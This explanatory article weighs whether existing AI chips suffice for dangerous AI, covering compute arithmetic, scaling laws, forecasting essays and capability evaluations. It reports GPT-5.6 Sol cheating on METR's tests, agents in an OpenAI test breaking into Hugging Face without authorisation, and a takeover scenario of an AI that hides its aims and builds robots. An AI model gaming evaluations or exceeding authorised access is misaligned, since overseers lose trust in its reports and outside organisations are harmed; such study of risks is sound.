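# Whether current computing power is enough for dangerous AI

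## What would it mean for current computing power to be enough?

Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) build their leading systems from fairly simple methods and very large amounts of computing power. The human brain seems to learn far more from each example and each calculation than those systems do. Some AI safety researchers infer that existing hardware could support an AI capable of mass harm if someone either runs current methods on more of it or finds methods that need less. Critics reply that nobody knows what the better methods are, that finding them also takes hardware, and that current methods may stop improving no matter how much anyone spends. The answer matters to governments because they can count chips and restrict their sale, which is hard to do with ideas.

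AI researchers call computing power "compute" and measure it in FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as an addition or multiplication, on decimal numbers. A computation's size is its total number of FLOP, while a machine's speed is the number it performs each second, written FLOP/s. "Current compute" means the AI chips installed worldwide in late 2026.

### How a language model uses compute

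Nearly all the systems in this dispute are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic in which adjustable numbers, called parameters, determine how an input becomes an output. Language models handle text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Most use the transformer, a network design from 2017 that computes, for each token, how much weight to give the surrounding tokens.

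Training sets the parameters. A program feeds text to the network, compares its prediction of each next token with the actual token, and shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. Inference means using the finished model. The parameters stay fixed, and the network turns a question into an answer one token at a time.

A simple rule gives the compute that training takes:

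training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The 6 comes from counting operations. To process one token, the network multiplies by each parameter once and adds the result to a running sum, which makes 2 FLOP per parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as many, another 4. The rule ignores some smaller computations, such as comparing tokens with one another, which grow when the texts are very long. It counts only active parameters because many models send each token through only part of the network. DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for any one token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so its training took about 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is a 33 followed by 23 zeros. Each increase of one in the exponent is a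 factor of ten, or an order of magnitude.

Inference needs only the 2 FLOP per active parameter, so DeepSeek-V3 uses about 74 billion FLOP for each token it processes. A good gaming card can do that much arithmetic more than a thousand times a second, but it doesn't have enough memory to hold the model. At one byte per parameter, the model takes up 671 gigabytes, and Nvidia's RTX 4090, a top gaming card of 2022, has 24. Training the model on that one card would take some 1,600 years, even if the model fitted in its memory. Much confusion in this debate comes from quoting the compute needed to run an AI when the question is about the compute needed to create it, or the reverse.

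The rule also covers only pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token. Developers then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks such as coding problems and a program strengthens whatever led to success. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) points out that pretraining loss, the standard measure of a model's prediction error, does not depend on this second stage. Jared Kaplan is chief science officer of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, the Chinese news site IT之家 reports an example from his article. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, have almost the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on an index that combines many tests of ability. A figure for training compute that leaves out reinforcement learning may therefore miss much of what made the model capable.

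### The scale of the numbers

AI hardware is usually measured against the H100, a data-centre chip from Nvidia. *AI Chip Sales*, a database from the research organisation Epoch AI, converts every other chip into H100-equivalents by comparing rated peak speeds. An H100 reaches about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers and twice that with less precise 8-bit ones. The table uses the 16-bit speed throughout.

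How much could an existing cluster train? By Epoch AI's estimate the Colossus 1 site in Memphis reached the equivalent of 200,000 H100s in February 2025. Chips in a large training run spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other, so suppose that 40% of the peak speed goes into useful arithmetic. Over 100 days that gives

200,000 × 9.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s × 0.4 × 8.64 million seconds ≈ 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

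The hardware rows below use the same calculation, with the same 40% and 100 days. The model rows show how much computation was used to train each model.

| | Peak speed (FLOP/s) | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| One RTX 4090 gaming card | 1.7 × 10¹⁴ | 6 × 10²⁰ in 100 days |
| One H100 | 9.9 × 10¹⁴ | 3.4 × 10²¹ in 100 days |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | – | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI, 2023) | – | about 2 × 10²⁵ |
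| Most Claude models released in 2026 | – | under 10²⁶ |
| Grok 4 (xAI, 2025) | – | about 5 × 10²⁶ |
| Cluster of 200,000 H100s | 2 × 10²⁰ | 7 × 10²⁶ in 100 days |
| Colossus 2, about 1.1 million H100-equivalents | 1.1 × 10²¹ | 4 × 10²⁷ in 100 days |
| All AI chips, late 2026, perhaps 40 million H100-equivalents | 4 × 10²² | 1.4 × 10²⁹ in 100 days |

The cluster could repeat DeepSeek-V3's training in about half a day, GPT-4's in about three days, and Grok 4's in about ten weeks. OpenAI and xAI never published the total training compute for GPT-4 and Grok 4, so the times for those two models are based on outside estimates. The Grok 4 estimate was the largest that Epoch AI had published for any model as of September 2025.

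Public estimates of the training compute used for any single closed model at the 2026 frontier are no better than guesses. Since 4 December 2026, however, there has been a public upper limit for a group of these models. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes Anthropic as saying that most of its frontier models used no more than 10²⁶ FLOP, many of them well below that, and adds that the count includes reinforcement learning. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进*, Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish said that outsiders generally overestimate the company's training compute, and that the models under this limit include some that pushed the frontier forward.

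Because of the word "most", though, the statement is consistent with Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more, as Vladimir Nesov notes in a reply to backslashN. He assumes 3 × 10²⁶ for one of them, which is a guess. In November 2026, OpenAI disclosed a different quantity, the prediction error of its models, which fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to about 0.76 for a recent milestone, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. An outsider cannot convert such an error into FLOP without knowing the method and data behind it.

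If Anthropic's statement is right, some of the most capable models of 2026 took less than a fifth of the compute used to train Grok 4 a year earlier, and the 200,000-chip cluster could train one in about two weeks.

The figures in the hardware rows are less precise than they look. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle, Indiana, first with about 1,037 megawatts in November 2026, ahead of Colossus 2 with 946 and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, with 824. Epoch AI expects about four in five of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. The order changes when sites are ranked by H100-equivalents, because some do more computation per watt. Epoch AI projected 1.1 million H100-equivalents for Colossus 2 from July 2026, and expects no site to have meaningfully more until the second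 half of 2027. Owners also divide their sites among many jobs and customers, so a site's total capacity doesn't show how much computing power a single training run uses.

The last row is an extrapolation. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025. The combined peak speed of all AI chips ever sold rose 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, according to a Russian press report of Epoch's figures, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026). A year of growth at that rate would bring the 16 million to roughly 40 million.

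Peak speed is a poor guide to how many copies of a finished model the world can run, because inference also depends heavily on memory and on the links between chips. By Epoch's separate index for inference by AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with tools), included in the same report, total capacity rose 4.6-fold over the same year. Epoch calculates the index from specifications, and in a check with one real model, a recent Nvidia chip delivered about half the predicted output. Still, the world's capacity to run AI has probably grown faster than its peak FLOP/s.

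### Enough for what?

In this debate, a dangerous capability is an ability that could cause mass harm. The term covers three quite different abilities, each with different hardware requirements.

One way AI could be dangerous is by giving people who intend harm a skill they lack, such as breaking into computer systems or making a pathogen. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a controlled test in which GLM 5.3, a model whose parameters anyone can download, built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. The model worked backwards from security fixes that had not yet reached users. Breaking into a browser is much less serious than mass harm, but the costs show that once someone has paid to train a model, each attacker needs only a little computing power to run it.

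The danger from automated AI research is less direct. An AI that does the work of AI researchers could lead to more capable successors faster than people can examine them. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* states that AI systems have begun to automate more of the process of building themselves. Outsiders can't easily judge how far this has gone. When METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, studied the question at Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Automated research needs hardware both to run the AI researchers and to run the experiments they design.

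The gravest case is an AI so powerful that people can no longer stop or correct it. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (Byrnes, 2023) discusses a system that seeks power over the long term and might manufacture pandemics or trigger a nuclear war. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches capable humans across nearly all intellectual work, including new science.) Such a system would have reason to hold back while it needed people to supply electricity and make replacement chips. Whether it needs them depends partly on inference compute, the computing power required to run it. If an ordinary chip can control a robot, one robot could build a second from salvaged parts, and those two could build more. Byrnes says this scenario basically wouldn't work if each robot needed 10,000 high-end chips.

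People also disagree about whether "enough" is a fixed level of ability or depends on what other AIs can do. Byrnes argues that the absolute level is what matters for an engineered pandemic, even though responsible organisations with a million chips could presumably always run a better AI than a careless person with a few. The organisations with the best AI may not use it to protect everybody else, he says, just as capable governments have failed to ban gain-of-function research, the experiments that make viruses more dangerous. His conclusion seems right where attack is much easier than defence. It is less clear for software, where a program's owner can run the same model first and fix the flaws it finds.

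### Three claims under one sentence

"Current compute is enough" can mean at least three things, and people who argue about it often slide from one to another.

The claim that current computing power is enough can mean that present methods produce the dangerous capability in question in training runs of the size developers already carry out, up to several times 10²⁶ FLOP. This is the only one of the three claims that tests on existing models can confirm directly. A model that shows the capability under fair conditions confirms the claim, but a failure is weaker evidence against it, because the testers may not have found the instructions or tools that would have brought the capability out.

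The claim that current computing power is enough can also mean that present methods would produce dangerous AI if one developer gave them most of the world's chips. This is the scale-up claim, and no developer has come close to testing it. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI, probably the largest user among the leading developers, at about 1.7 million H100-equivalents in December 2025, roughly a tenth of what was then running worldwide. About half of OpenAI's compute that year went to serving customers. The figure in the bottom row of the table is almost 300 times the figure for Grok 4.

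Evidence for the scale-up claim has to be an extrapolation from scaling laws, the fitted formulas for how prediction error falls as a model's size and training data grow. It also needs an argument that lower error brings the dangerous ability with it. A model with DeepSeek-V3's proportions that used the whole 1.4 × 10²⁹ FLOP would have about 200 times as many parameters and train on about 200 times as much text, some 3,000 trillion tokens, and someone would have to find or make that much text worth learning from. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of global compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, so an effort to pool chips would not need the whole world's consent. It would have to join many sites into one training run, however, and Epoch AI calls even a cluster of several campuses uncommon and demonstrated only below the frontier scale.

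The third meaning is that existing chips, perhaps very few of them, would be enough with better methods. Byrnes thinks there is a 75% chance that one gaming PC with an RTX 4090 could run an AGI at human speed, and by AGI he means something that can do science like the mathematician John von Neumann. His estimate covers running the system, not training it, and assumes that somebody already knows how to build it and has spent a few years making it efficient. He presents all his figures as rough estimates. When he wrote, the median forecast on the prediction site Metaculus was that AI on a par with humans would need 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s five years after its first demonstration, which is about 300 H100s at peak speed. Byrnes thinks this is too high by at least three and a half orders of magnitude, even though, as he points out, the forecasters had a much less demanding kind of AI in mind.

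The better-methods claim is hard to test on today's models because it concerns methods that nobody has yet. Its supporters point to the human brain, which produces human intelligence with a finite amount of computation, and to how quickly the compute needed for a given ability has been falling. Neither argument establishes when anyone will find the method or how much hardware the search will use.

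The claims are also partly independent. If training at the present scale is enough for some danger, then training at a larger scale presumably is too, so the first claim implies the second. The better-methods claim depends on neither. Present methods could stop improving with scale, which would make the scale-up claim false, and researchers could still find a better method later. Chips that companies had already bought for other purposes would then be available to run it immediately, and AI ability could jump suddenly. Researchers call such a stock of chips a hardware overhang, and it grows each year that factories keep shipping chips and nobody finds the method.

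## Why does crude scaling suggest that less compute could do?

The better-methods claim draws much of its appeal from how crude the present methods are. Set out in steps, the reasoning is:

1. Developers took a simple method, gave it more parameters, more text and more compute, and got a broad range of abilities.
2. The method is wasteful: it spends far more compute than those abilities need.
3. So a better method could produce the same abilities with less compute than developers have spent.
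4. So a better method running on all the compute that exists could produce abilities well beyond today's.

Most of the material comes from four essays published between 2019 and 2023, though not all of them were meant to show that less compute would be enough.

### The essays behind the argument

In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, reviewed 70 years of AI research and concluded that building human knowledge into a system helps at first but later holds it back. He argued that search and learning eventually win because they keep improving as compute grows. Chess researchers spent years building human understanding of the game into their programs, but the program that beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 relied on massive search. The same thing happened in Go twenty years later, where the winning programs also learned by playing against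 themselves. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems that contained hand-written knowledge of words and the human vocal tract.

This supports little beyond the first step of the argument. The methods that won in Sutton's examples used more compute than their rivals, and they won because compute kept getting cheaper. Anyone who hopes for a method that needs less compute has to explain why it won't be another clever design that a cruder one overtakes. A more efficient way of learning might escape that objection, since learning is one of the two things Sutton recommends, but a system full of hand-written knowledge would not.

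The writer Gwern Branwen made the charge of waste in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, published in 2020 soon after OpenAI announced GPT-3. The model had 175 billion parameters, 117 times as many as its predecessor, and could learn a new task from a few examples in its input, which nobody had designed it to do. Gwern described it as "trained in the dumbest way possible". He pointed out that the network design was two years old and already obsolete, that the training text would have fitted on a laptop, and that the way OpenAI cut text into tokens made arithmetic needlessly hard. The 200,000-chip cluster in Memphis could repeat GPT-3's training, which took about 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP, in a little over an hour.

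Gwern explains how learning to guess the next piece of text could produce more than fluent nonsense by following a network through its training. The network first learns which letters are common, which cuts its error from 8 bits per character to about 5 (one bit is the uncertainty of a coin toss). Learning spelling and punctuation brings the error down to 3 or 4 bits, and at about 2 the sentences begin to make sense. Many of the remaining errors are about things like who in a story is still alive, or whether ice cream melts in a freezer, and the network can reduce them only by getting those things right. For example, a network can memorise thousands of sums, but the web contains too many to memorise, and past some point a procedure for adding takes up less of the network than a list of answers.

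All this is a conjecture about what happens inside the network. Gwern says he had never found the reasoning convincing before GPT-3, because the necessary text might not exist or the networks might have to be impossibly large. GPT-3's results changed his mind. He also described a hardware overhang in the AI industry of 2020. Google's laboratories had the chips, money and people to build such a model, and in his view they lacked only the belief that it would work. That overhang, though, consisted of chips that no one had yet used to run the existing method on a larger scale.

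In *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* (2021), Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster of AI progress, argues that evolution would have produced an intricate and efficient brain even if a large, simple network would have worked as well for an engineer with ample electricity. He is answering the common objection that AI to match the brain must be far away because the brain is intricate, efficient and poorly understood. A brain ten times larger would need ten times the energy and would hardly fit through the birth canal, and a childhood ten times longer would leave the child exposed to predators for ten times as long. Evolution would therefore have favored clever shortcuts over greater size or longer training.

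Kokotajlo uses flight as a precedent. He guessed that engines' power-to-weight ratio had determined when people would fly, and then had an assistant collect the data. Aeroplanes appeared at about the time that engines matched bird muscle on that ratio, although engineers still didn't understand how birds soar. More power made a working design easier to find because more of the possible designs would work, though bad ones still failed. Leonardo's machine would have stayed on the ground even with an engine a hundred times stronger. Kokotajlo expects compute to help AI researchers in the same way, but he calls the precedent weak evidence because it is a single case. Flight may also have been the easier problem, since insects, birds, bats and pterosaurs each evolved it separately, while only one living species has human intelligence.

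*Will scaling work?* (Patel, 2023) presents the dispute as a debate between two invented characters, a Believer and a Skeptic. The Believer marvels that he could write the basic structure of a model like GPT-4 in a few hundred lines of Python. He says that most of the training text is irrelevant, much of it from shopping sites, and that predicting the next token has little to do with any job people want done. Yet OpenAI built GPT-4 this way for 0.03% of Microsoft's yearly revenue. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers for his podcast, gave a 70% chance that scaling, better algorithms and better hardware would together bring AGI by 2040. That figure combines all three, so it doesn't show how much he expected from better methods alone.

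### What a hundred times the compute buys

How wasteful the present route is depends on how quickly extra compute improves a model. The best-known scaling law comes from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), by Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. They trained more than 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted this formula to the results:

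L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, the average over all tokens of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the error that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is not fully predictable. The A term is the extra error from the network's limited size, and the B term is the extra error from limited training text. More compute can shrink only the A and B terms, which together make up the reducible error.

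The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, α = 0.34, B = 410.7 and β = 0.28. The team tested its findings by building a model called Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens. For a model of that size the formula gives

L = 1.69 + 0.0835 + 0.1632 ≈ 1.937,

so the reducible error is about 0.247. Now give the model ten times the parameters and ten times the text, which takes 100 times the training compute. The two terms fall to 0.0382 and 0.0856, and the reducible error to about 0.124. A hundredfold increase in compute has halved it. In terms of probability, the typical figure that the model assigns to the correct next token (the geometric mean) rises from about 14% to 16%, and even a perfect predictor would reach only 18%.

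These constants later turned out to be wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from the position and colour of dots in a published chart, and found that the formula did not fit them. One cause was that DeepMind's fitted β of 0.2849 had been cut to 0.28, which inflates the text term by about 13% for a typical dataset. The other was that the fitting program averaged errors it should have added up, and so stopped before finding the best values. This mistake also made the margins of error so narrow that justifying them would have taken some 600,000 training runs. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) refitted the data again, with 217 of the smaller runs, and got a third set of constants. The table applies each set to a model of Chinchilla's size.

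| Constants | E | A | α | B | β | Reducible error | After 100 times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published in 2022 | 1.69 | 406 | 0.34 | 411 | 0.28 | 0.247 | 0.124 |
| Corrected in 2024 | 1.82 | 482 | 0.348 | 2,085 | 0.366 | 0.157 | 0.069 |
| Refitted in 2026 | 1.91 | 511 | 0.351 | about 14,100 | 0.459 | 0.118 | 0.049 |

Returns are slow in all three estimates, with 100 times the compute removing between 50% and 59% of the reducible error. The estimates differ by a factor of two in the initial amount of reducible error, and so in how much the method could still improve. The procedure behind the first two rows is still widely used, according to *Ambiguous Fits* (2026), which examines how hard it is to determine such constants precisely.

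Slow returns also make small improvements in method valuable. On any of the three sets, doubling the compute of a Chinchilla-sized model removes only 10% to 13% of its reducible error. If a change in method removes that much, the developer doesn't need to double the hardware to get the same result.

Chinchilla was itself an example of using training compute more efficiently. DeepMind's earlier model Gopher used the same amount of compute, but had four times as many parameters and was trained on about a quarter as much text. A scaling law that Jared Kaplan and others at OpenAI published in 2020 had encouraged such choices. It implied that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model about 5.4 times larger and use only 1.9 times as much text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) attributes the error to Kaplan's team extrapolating from the early stages of training runs instead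 of from finished runs.

The better split follows from the formula. With 6 × N × D held fixed, the loss is lowest where αA/N^α equals βB/D^β, the point at which a slightly larger model and slightly more text would help equally. The best N then grows in proportion to compute raised to the power β/(α + β). As *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) explains, α and β are close to each other, so this power is about a half, and the best ratio of text to parameters hardly changes with scale. The ratio is about 20 tokens per parameter. (The constants published in 2022 imply 70, which should have been a warning, since the team built Chinchilla with 20.)

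By the corrected constants, a model with the better split would have needed about half of Gopher's compute to reach Gopher's predicted error. So a large part of the compute behind a leading model was wasted, and researchers could avoid that waste without a new chip or a new kind of network. But the boldest version of the better-methods claim, that a handful of chips could do the work of a data centre, would require a saving far larger than a factor of two.

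### From lower error to a given ability

Nobody fears a model for its prediction error, and no formula turns a lower error into a particular ability.

The loss is an average over every token, and most tokens are easy to predict. Gwern compares a model that uses the right pronoun for a woman's name with one that picks "he" or "she" at random. Any reader would notice the difference at once, but it changes the loss by less than 0.02 bits per character. Errors of logic over a long passage contribute less than a ten-thousandth of a bit. A model could therefore gain or lose the ability to follow a long argument with almost no change in its loss.

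Loss can also fall while some abilities get worse. Chinchilla predicted every category of text in a large test collection better than Gopher, and it scored 67.6% against Gopher's 60.0% on MMLU, an exam that covers 57 subjects. But Hoffmann and colleagues report that it did worse in four of those subjects, including college mathematics and formal logic. The overall gain may not mean much for reasoning either. Patel's Skeptic complains that many MMLU questions test memory, such as one about who was president when Bill Clinton was born. Ability can also rise without a change in loss, as it did between GPT-4o and o1.

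People who tried to bridge this gap in advance did badly. In 2020 Gwern projected how far the loss would fall with another thousandfold increase in compute, but said he didn't know what the resulting model would be able to do and knew of nobody who did. The essay *larger language models may disappoint you*, written when GPT-3 was still the standard of comparison, predicted that larger models would not be "smart" in any way that GPT-3 was not. That prediction is hard to reconcile with the working browser attacks that GLM 5.3 built.

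The Skeptic in Patel's debate estimates from a literal reading of the scaling curves that training an AI reliable enough to write a scientific paper would take 10³⁵ FLOP. All the AI chips in the world would need roughly 200,000 years to do that much training. He regards writing a paper as the minimum an AI would have to do before it could automate AI research. But Anthropic reports that AI already automates part of its research, and the models it uses cannot have taken more than a tiny fraction of 10³⁵ FLOP to train. Although automating part of the research falls short of automating all of it, the gap in compute is so large that the estimate looks useless for predicting when such abilities will appear.

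The failure of the Skeptic's estimate helps the case that less compute could do, because ability arrived much earlier than a literal reading of the curves allowed. But it doesn't help anyone predict the next ability. If the link between error and ability is loose enough for an ability to arrive this early, the next one could also arrive later than expected.

### Whether waste leaves room for a cheaper method

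Patel's two characters agree that language models learn inefficiently but draw opposite conclusions. The Believer thinks the inefficiency leaves room for improvement. If a model learns this much from mostly irrelevant text and an ill-suited task, better text and a better task should teach it as much with less training. The Skeptic thinks the inefficiency is a sign that models fail to generalise. A model that has read what would take a person 20,000 years still reasons poorly, he says, and two billion years' worth of reading might not fix that.

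If irrelevant text is to blame for the waste, cleaner text should help right away. There is some evidence that it does. Besiroglu and colleagues cite a finding by Bi and colleagues that with higher-quality data the best model uses fewer tokens per parameter. If the problem is instead how networks learn from each example, cleaner text will help somewhat, but removing most of the waste will take a new way of learning. The Skeptic doubts that one will come soon, because the step from the LSTM, a network design of the 1990s, to the transformer took over 20 years, and he thinks an even bigger step would be necessary. Measurements of how fast the compute needed for a given ability has been falling suggest faster progress than his example does.

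Kokotajlo's aeroplane analogy supports the scale-up claim, because it suggests that a crude design can be enough when power is plentiful. Birds showed that efficient flight was possible, but engineers succeeded without that efficiency by using stronger engines and burning more energy. The analogy doesn't settle the matter in the Believer's favour, because it gives no reason to expect that anyone will soon match the efficient original. Kokotajlo says that energy efficiency "turned out to be insufficiently necessary" for flight. He accepts that learning from little data might be different, since an AI that had to run a company or lead an army couldn't be allowed thousands of mistakes before it got good at the job. An objector would have to show both that learning from little data is necessary and that it will not follow soon after models grow larger. Kokotajlo sketches such a case and calls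 it a good argument, but says he isn't yet persuaded.

People can know for decades that something is possible without managing to do it. Patel mentions fusion power, which physics allows but engineers have not made practical. Gwern makes a related point in favour of scaling, which is that it is easier to make something efficient once it exists. If he is right, AI's present abilities should fairly reliably come to need less compute, because researchers know what they are aiming for and can test whether they have achieved it. They have no such example to work from for abilities that no AI has yet shown, and the fourth step of the argument depends on abilities of that kind.

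The methods are also less crude than they were. In 2020 Gwern listed what a more serious effort might include, such as training on video and images as well as text, and reinforcement learning on thousands of tasks. In October 2025 he added a note that this had roughly happened. Developers have already made some of the improvements he pointed to, and today's abilities are partly the result, so GPT-3's failings are poor evidence of how much waste remains in the models of 2026. Patel's few hundred lines of code describe only the network. They leave out the selection of data, the practice tasks and the software that keeps thousands of chips working together, which took much of the later effort.

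Suppose someone does find a method 100 times as efficient. Today's abilities would then take a hundredth of the compute, as in the third step. It is less clear what the method would do with all of today's compute. If it works like the old one with 100 times the hardware, it would roughly halve the reducible error, according to the formula. That might produce an AI that can do original science, or a somewhat better version of what already exists. A method that changed the exponents would gain more with every increase in scale, but neither Gwern's complaints about GPT-3 nor the Believer's about its training text show that such a method exists.

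Developers have been more successful at predicting a model's error than its abilities. As Patel's Believer points out, OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final performance from runs that used as little as a ten-thousandth of its compute. All the AI chips of late 2026, running for 100 days, could supply about 7,000 times GPT-4's training compute. If the developer could find enough text, forecasting the loss at that scale would require extrapolating no further than OpenAI already has. Nobody has a comparable record of predicting which abilities come with the lower loss. The Believer asks why a limit should lie just between mediocre and advanced reasoning, when models have already passed so many supposed limits. That is a fair question for anyone who claims to know where progress will stop, but being unable to locate a limit is not evidence that none exists.

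## Which dangerous abilities has existing compute already produced?

People can test an existing model for dangerous abilities instead of predicting them from its error. In tests from 2025 and 2026, the results varied by type of danger. Existing compute has produced AI that can take over a weakly defended computer network by itself, and OpenAI believes that its model GPT-6 Astra can also break into well-defended systems. Models answer biology questions better than specialists do, but there is little direct evidence of how much they help someone in a laboratory. AI speeds up AI research but can't do all of it. No published test has shown a system that could overpower human control.

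### Attacks on computer systems

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, tests models on simulated company networks that contain deliberate weaknesses. One of these, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, was the first model to complete all 32. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, it succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview also solved 73% of AISI's expert-level tasks, each of which tests a single skill. Before April 2025, no model could solve any task at that level.

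AISI later received a newer version of the same model, which took over the network in 6 of 10 attempts. The newer version also completed a second simulation, built around industrial control systems, in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had finished that simulation before. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 took over the first network in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*.

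The simulated networks are easy targets. Nobody defends them, they lack common security software, the model isn't penalised for setting off alarms, and it starts with access to the network. AISI therefore concludes only that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended systems once it is inside, and says it can't be sure how the model would do against good defences. But the tests also understate what the model can do, because AISI stopped each attempt after 100 million tokens, when the results were still improving.

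AISI's shorter tasks have become too easy to measure the best models. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of task leading models complete 80% of the time, measured in human working time, had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then far exceeded this trend. Mythos Preview succeeded on every attempt at all six tasks that take an expert eight hours or more, so AISI can't tell from them where the model's limit lies.

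OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) places Astra at the company's Critical level for cybersecurity, where it had never placed a model before. A model reaches that level if it can, without human help, find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and build working attacks on them, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets given only a general goal. In expert-led tests, Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working attacks. OpenAI also gave Astra 20 recently disclosed browser flaws, because it might have seen older ones in training. While working on them, Astra found and used two more that nobody had known about.

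The browser and the operating system are well-protected software, so this evidence goes beyond AISI's simulations. But OpenAI is evaluating its own product, and it doesn't describe an attack on a whole organisation with human defenders. The company has since restricted a specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, to approved security customers. In testing, that model found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in Firefox, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*.

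AI agents have also broken into a real company. In July 2026, agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI got into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. METR reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. OpenAI had not authorised the attack, and Astra was not involved. The incident shows better than a simulation could that AI can get into a working organisation, but one success is weak evidence of how often such attacks would succeed.

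None of this has yet caused mass harm. In late October, the commentator Zvi wrote in *AI #192* that AI-aided hacking had done no major damage because testers and well-meaning researchers had carried out most of the important break-ins. If he is right, the lack of damage depends on who has been using the best models, and major damage could occur even if the models become no more capable.

### Biological weapons

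AISI has compared models with specialists who have a doctorate or similar experience. The specialists answered 38% of its biology questions and 48% of its chemistry questions correctly. Leading models have far surpassed them in biology and are catching up fast in chemistry, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. AISI adds that knowledge alone is far from enough to match the help a trained researcher gives in a laboratory. It also tests models on writing laboratory procedures and working out why an experiment failed, and has seen considerable progress in both.

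Anthropic's CB-1 threshold covers help with making known chemical or biological weapons, and its higher CB-2 threshold covers help with making new ones. Claude Opus 5.5 was released in September 2026 with a system card, a report on its abilities and risks, in which Anthropic judged that the model had reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

A company may treat a model as having crossed a danger threshold without having shown that it would help anyone make a weapon. In July 2025, ChatGPT agent became the first product OpenAI treated as High in biology, the level at which a model could meaningfully help a beginner cause severe biological harm. OpenAI said it was acting as a precaution and had no definitive evidence that the product could give such help, according to Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent*. Experts who assessed the product saw the most potential for it to help people who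 already had laboratory experience.

Shen Zhou Hong and colleagues tested more directly whether AI helps beginners do laboratory work, in a randomised trial published in February 2026. They gave 153 novices a chain of biology tasks and let some of them use AI models from mid-2025. The whole chain was completed by 5.2% of those with AI and 6.6% of those without, which is not a significant difference. The groups were nearly equal in size, so this is about four people and five. With so few people finishing, the trial would probably have missed even a doubling of the success rate. It is evidence against the idea that mid-2025 models could turn most beginners into competent virologists, but it shows little about 2026 models or about how much AI helps people with training. Nobody appears to have published a comparable trial with newer models.

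Whether the ability leads to harm also depends on the filters developers put around their models. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a commentary on the company's own assessment, notes that Anthropic discovered an eleven-month gap in its filters. Anthropic still rated the risk from known chemical and biological weapons as no higher than low. Outsiders can't easily check that rating, because it depends on who used the models in those months as well as what the models could do.

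### Automated AI research

In June 2026 METR judged that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol would not make fully automated AI research possible. METR usually measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a person would need for the software tasks that the model completes half the time. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, it caught the model cheating more often than any other public model it had run in the same setup. The model's time horizon is about 11 hours if cheating attempts count as failures, 71 hours if they are discarded, and more than 270 hours if they count as successes. METR trusted none of these figures and relied instead on other test scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend in AI abilities.

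OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that by October its agents completed 46% of the company's research tasks that take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of those that take four to eight hours, up from 13%. Agents succeeded by themselves in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but in only 35% of those that involved launching one. OpenAI says that people remain central to the work.

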